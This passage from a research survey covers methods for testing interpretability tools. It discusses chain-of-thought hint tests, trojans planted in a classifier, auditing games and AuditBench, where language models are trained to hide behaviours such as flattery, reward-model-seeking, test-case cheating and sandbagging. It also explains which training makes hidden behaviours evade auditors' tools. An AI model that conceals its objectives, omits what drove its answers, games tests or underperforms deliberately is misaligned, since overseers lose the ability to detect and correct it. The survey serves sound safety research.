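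*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. According to Young's summary, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the study's result as less than 20%, possibly because the two summaries refer to different sets of hints. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Even when training rewards made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

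Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. The low rates in Anthropic's study are therefore not typical of all reasoning models.

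The rates also depend on who or what judges whether the model acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more than chance would predict. A ten-point difference between two studies could easily come from the classifiers alone.

Where the tester looks for acknowledgments of the hint affects the result even more. Using a keyword search, Young found them in the models' reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

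### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text leaves out most of a model's computation, so an explanation's failure to mention the hint doesn't prove that the stated reasons had no effect.

They first ran the usual test on three small language models, and it classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful for every type of hint. They then replaced the reasoning in those explanations with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the experiments and in up to 60% in one. In those cases, the model depended on the text it had written, even though the text did not mention the hint.

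Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma at $k = 16$ and below 50% for the other two models. For hints placed in metadata or marked by black squares, generating more explanations made little difference. They take the rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, since a truly unfaithful model would not mention the hint however many explanations it generated.

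This inference is weak, because the chance of at least one success rises quickly even if each success is rare. If a single explanation mentions the hint with probability $q$, the chance for 16 explanations is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{16}$$

which is already 90% when $q$ is only 0.13. A model that left out the professor 87% of the time would pass, but a user normally reads one explanation, not sixteen.

Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger argument by measuring how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the written reasoning. They find that part of the effect can pass through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. For example, a model that has read the professor's opinion may write an argument for B that then leads it to answer B. Because the argument is a cause of the answer, it is wrong to call it a story made up afterwards.

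The omission is still serious, though, for someone who wants to know why the model chose B. The reader sees an argument about the subject and would expect the same answer without the mention of the professor, but the tester selected exactly the cases in which the answer was different. The explanation therefore fails Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that an explanation be accurate as its readers will interpret it, even if every sentence in it influenced the answer.

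Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they recommend using hint tests together with others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses a different test, which inserts an error into the reasoning and measures whether the rest of the text follows from it. If the model silently corrects the error or ignores it, the answer did not depend on the written steps. A hint test cannot detect this, because a model can mention the hint and still write reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

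## Hidden behaviours: tests in which an investigator must find what was trained in

In most tests with planted cues, the tester gives the explainer an input that contains the cue and checks whether the explanation mentions it. An engineer who suspects a fault in a real model has no such input and may not know what kind of fault to look for. Some researchers therefore test explainers by training an unusual behaviour into a model and asking an investigator, who is not told what the behaviour is, to find it with the explainer's help. The researchers know the answer, so they can mark the investigator's report fairly easily.

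The result depends on the investigator as well as the explainer. A good investigator may find the behaviour just by using the model, and a poor one may overlook a correct explanation. To learn what the explainer contributes, the designer has to compare equally capable investigators with and without it.

### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types, in a ResNet-50 classifier by altering a small share of its ImageNet training data. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present.

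| Type | Example | How the researchers planted it | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 images | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | Redrew 1 in 3,000 images in the style of another picture | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork gives "cicada" | Relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images, all of which already contained the object | 31–43% |

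Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one class of image. A green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and a test on such images would not show what the triggers do.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, using images that already contained a patch. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. They compared the methods with an edge filter, which ignores the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge filter. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did modestly better than the filter on average.

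This measure penalises methods that give both positive and negative scores. Suppose a map gives 1 to half of the pixels in the patch, −1 to the other half and 0 to everything outside. It marks exactly the right region, but its correlation with the mask is zero. Some of the 16 methods may therefore have found the patch and still scored badly. Even so, a person looking for a fault would get little help from a map that resembles the mask less than an edge drawing does.

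An attribution map also needs an image that contains the trigger, which an investigator usually lacks. Casper and colleagues therefore turned to feature synthesis, which constructs an image that pushes the network towards a chosen output. Some of these methods adjust an image until one neuron responds strongly. Others construct a patch that changes the network's answer wherever someone pastes it, and some of those use an image generator to make the patch look more like a real object. SNAFUE, one of the researchers' own methods, searches a large collection of photographs for pieces that affect the network as a constructed patch does.

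The researchers tested nine such methods by surveying 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a single method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. Participants tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time on average. If everyone who recognised the trigger chose it and everyone else guessed, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% had recognised it, since $0.43 + 0.57/8 \approx 0.50$.

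SNAFUE and the methods based on an image generator were among the best, and three methods showed no convincing sign of working. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method was generally successful for the style trojans.

Finding a real fault would be harder than finding these trojans. The methods were given the trojan's wrong answer, such as "cicada", and only had to find what causes it. The people then saw the correct trigger among their eight options. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults. But they do not think a poor result proves that a tool is worthless, because 12 trojans and one kind of survey test only a small part of what a tool might be used for.

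### Auditing games with language models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran a search of this kind, known as an auditing game. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that rates its responses during training, and not to disclose this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams of human investigators discovered the objective.

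One technique was to inspect the latents of an SAE, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes. Other techniques used only the model's text, such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may bring out information that training suppressed in the model's replies.

Four teams are too few to show how much each technique contributed, and people who have learned the answer cannot play again. In a different game run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators with only ordinary access to the models' text could not identify which models were deliberately doing badly on tests.

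Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the investigation from scratch as often as necessary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the model that Marks and colleagues had trained and a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. These agents found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without the model's training data, which agents in earlier work had needed. This is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information for an investigator, but it comes from a single planted objective.

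### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made a much larger set of models, called AuditBench. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in total. One behaviour is constant flattery. Another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

The four versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to disclose it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations in which an assistant shows it, and half from invented documents that describe a model with it. The researchers then collected prompts that made the models admit to the behaviour. They trained some models to imitate replies that give nothing away. For the others, the training also penalised the replies that had revealed the behaviour. The researchers checked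 that all 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did.

The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

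| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of an automated behaviour test, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

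The three best tools make the model produce text in unusual ways, while a second language model, the helper, writes a wide variety of prompts. None of these tools examines the model's internals. Without the helper, they gave no benefit, largely because the agent used them rarely or badly. The agent never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Five tools used the model's activations. On models trained on documents and then trained to imitate harmless replies, these tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering lowered that average because it did 11 points worse than chat alone, while the other four tools averaged about 51%. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, were among the best. SAEs gave little benefit overall on any group of models.

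These gains did not carry over to harder targets. On models whose training had penalised disclosure, the activation tools did worse on average than chat alone, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. In the hardest group, models trained on conversations with that penalty, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with 224 runs per tool.

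One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. In the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents for AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent found it in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that use only text.

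Another model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fit only the test cases. The SAE gave a fairly direct clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A correct explanation can therefore fail this test if the investigator doesn't know how to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve. Their results measure how well an SAE works with a particular agent, and are only indirect evidence about whether its latents are faithful to the model.

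### Investigators without tools and models with nothing planted

AuditBench's results would be hard to interpret without the chat-only agent. This agent does just as well without an explainer as it does with one that has a success rate of 35%. That explainer would seem useful if the alternative were to guess among all the behaviours a model might have. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models' behaviour, also scores each tool by how much it improves on a predictor without it.

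Even with a chat-only agent for comparison, a test can measure false alarms only if some of the models have nothing planted in them and the investigator does not know which. Suppose that 1 in 100 models has a hidden behaviour, and that an investigator reports a hidden behaviour in 90% of those models and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the investigator would make 9 correct reports and 99 false ones, but a test that used only models with planted behaviours would show just the 90% success rate.

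AuditBench cannot measure this rate directly, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. The scoring also ignores wrong guesses, so an agent that makes one right guess and nine wrong ones can still succeed. Researchers could still roughly estimate the rate from the existing runs by counting how often agents named one of the 14 behaviours in a model trained for a different one.

Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not shown, and the agents wasted effort on these false alarms. Records from Petri also misled agents. Agents that read them tested ideas such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised, and they missed some behaviours that chat alone would have revealed. They found a model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the records, compared with 60 of 64 without them.

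However, an ordinary language model is an imperfect control. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent may report a real behaviour that nobody planted. A tester should look for the reported behaviour in the model's output before counting the report as false.

### Whether an explainer in words adds anything to the input text

Explainers that describe activations in words need their own control. Suppose a model is given a question about the currency of the United States, and an explainer correctly describes the model's activations as representing the dollar. Because the explainer is itself a language model, it may have inferred from the activations that the text mentions the United States, then supplied "dollar" from its own training. It would then name the right currency even if the model under study had never learned it.

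*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing two explainers with a baseline that receives the input text and the question but no activations. One explainer, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into another prompt without any training. The other, LIT, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. On six kinds of fact about countries, foods, athletes, products and stars, LIT and the baseline were each right 64% of the time with Llama. With Ministral, another language model, LIT was right 61% of the time and the baseline 68%. Patchscopes did much worse than the baseline with both models.

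They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. With the activations for every word, this method gave results similar to LIT's on most of the six kinds of fact. These questions therefore cannot show whether LIT ignores what the model being studied knows.

The researchers needed facts that only the model under study had been trained on, so they invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the model on their biographies. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when a person's name hinted at the attributes, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names gave no hint. When the attributes were invented too, both explainers scored zero. This last failure is less surprising, because the explainers would have had to produce attribute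 names that were not in their training data, whereas the shuffled attributes were ordinary countries and foods.

In a more damaging reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the explainer's language model on a new set of invented facts but did not train the model under study on them, so it contained no such facts for the explainer to find. LIT still gave the "right" answer 27% of the time, averaged over the six attributes. Its average was 24% when both models had been trained on such facts, so training the model under study on them made no visible difference to LIT's score. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so always giving the most common one would be right at least 10% of the time.

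Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations of a model that had learned the facts. The probe did about as well as LIT, so the activations may have contained little usable information about these people. That would explain a low score, but not answers about facts that the model never learned. The experiments used models with about 8 billion weights, and later explainers may do better.

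Natural language autoencoders pass one test of this kind easily. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model matched an account of an activation to the right activation out of 40 in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But a description of the input text might be enough to make the match. In line with Šekrst and Geld's argument about the training goal, the paper predicts that the explanations cannot reliably distinguish a true account from one with a single false claim.

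To check single claims, the tester must control what the inputs contain. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) builds stories and marketplace scenes by filling in a fixed template, so that a program can work out what each activation should contain without a judge.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses tasks that are closer to an audit. The explainer must reveal knowledge that the model has not expressed, identify whether a hint misled the model, or detect when the model makes something up without saying so. Scores on all the paper's tests rose early in the explainer's training, but further training could lower some of the auditing scores. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction of activations throughout, better reconstruction does not reliably indicate a more useful explainer.

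### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. If all the examples concern one subject, this training may leave traces that a natural behaviour would lack.

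Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces in 33 fine-tuned models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and calculated the average difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

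Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $i$. The differences were related to the fine-tuning even though the text was not. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and when the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

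They then gave the differences to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Differences and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

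A grade of 2 requires only a broad idea of the fine-tuning, such as that it concerned baking, so the 91% overstates how often the agent found the exact behaviour. For most of these models, an agent could learn the subject without asking the model any questions.

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by always favouring baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned models then did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested did better on unrelated text, as one would expect if the constant bias had been hurting their performance there.

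The traces mostly disappear when researchers mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent reached an average grade above 2. Mixing may also make the model learn the planted facts less well, an effect seen most clearly in a small version of Llama. Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations, which is how developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant, left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

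This objection weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. If planted behaviours are easy to find, an explainer that finds them may still miss natural ones, but failing to find even the planted ones counts heavily against it. The objection matters most for tools that compare a model with its original version. AuditBench applied SAEs and activation oracles to the planted model alone, and most of the behaviours were not easy to find with them.

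The method used to plant a behaviour can also affect how hard it is to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained three harmless quirks into 61 models of about a billion weights each: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often, in most cases to within 6 percentage points. Without this adjustment, a model could be easier to investigate only because it showed its quirk more often.

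They then tried activation oracles, steering and two methods that translate activations into words. Each tool's success varied greatly between models with the same quirk. One training method altered part of the developers' data for a late stage of the model's ordinary training, instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. This is closer to how a natural quirk might arise, and it often made the quirk harder to find. Otherwise, no training method consistently made detection easier or harder across quirks, tools and types of model.

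The quirk was usually much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating the responses of a model that already had it. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The models had a billion weights, which is very small for a language model, so the exact results may not carry over to larger models. But a tool's success on a model with a planted quirk clearly depends in part on how the model was trained. Szablewski and colleagues say their results cast substantial doubt on current models of this kind as tests of explainers.

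Researchers have not agreed on how to plant a behaviour realistically. AuditBench includes several kinds of training because nobody knows which best resembles a future model with a natural fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes scoring planted models on several signs of realism besides the strength of the behaviour, and finds that these signs are correlated with how easily investigators find the behaviour. It also warns that researchers could optimise for these signs without making the models more realistic. For its medical models, it recommends training on pairs of better and worse responses, moving the weights partway back towards the original model, and leaving out general chat data. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, recommend adding unrelated data, though they tested web text rather than chat.

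Researchers can sometimes test an explanation without planting a behaviour in the model, if they can confirm the finding another way. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the output of a natural language autoencoder, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of Russian. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

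Nobody had planted this fault, and the training data provided evidence independent of the explainer. But the researchers already knew that the model was switching languages, so they were looking for a cause, not an unknown behaviour. Cases like this also cannot give a success rate, because nobody can count the natural faults that an explainer missed.
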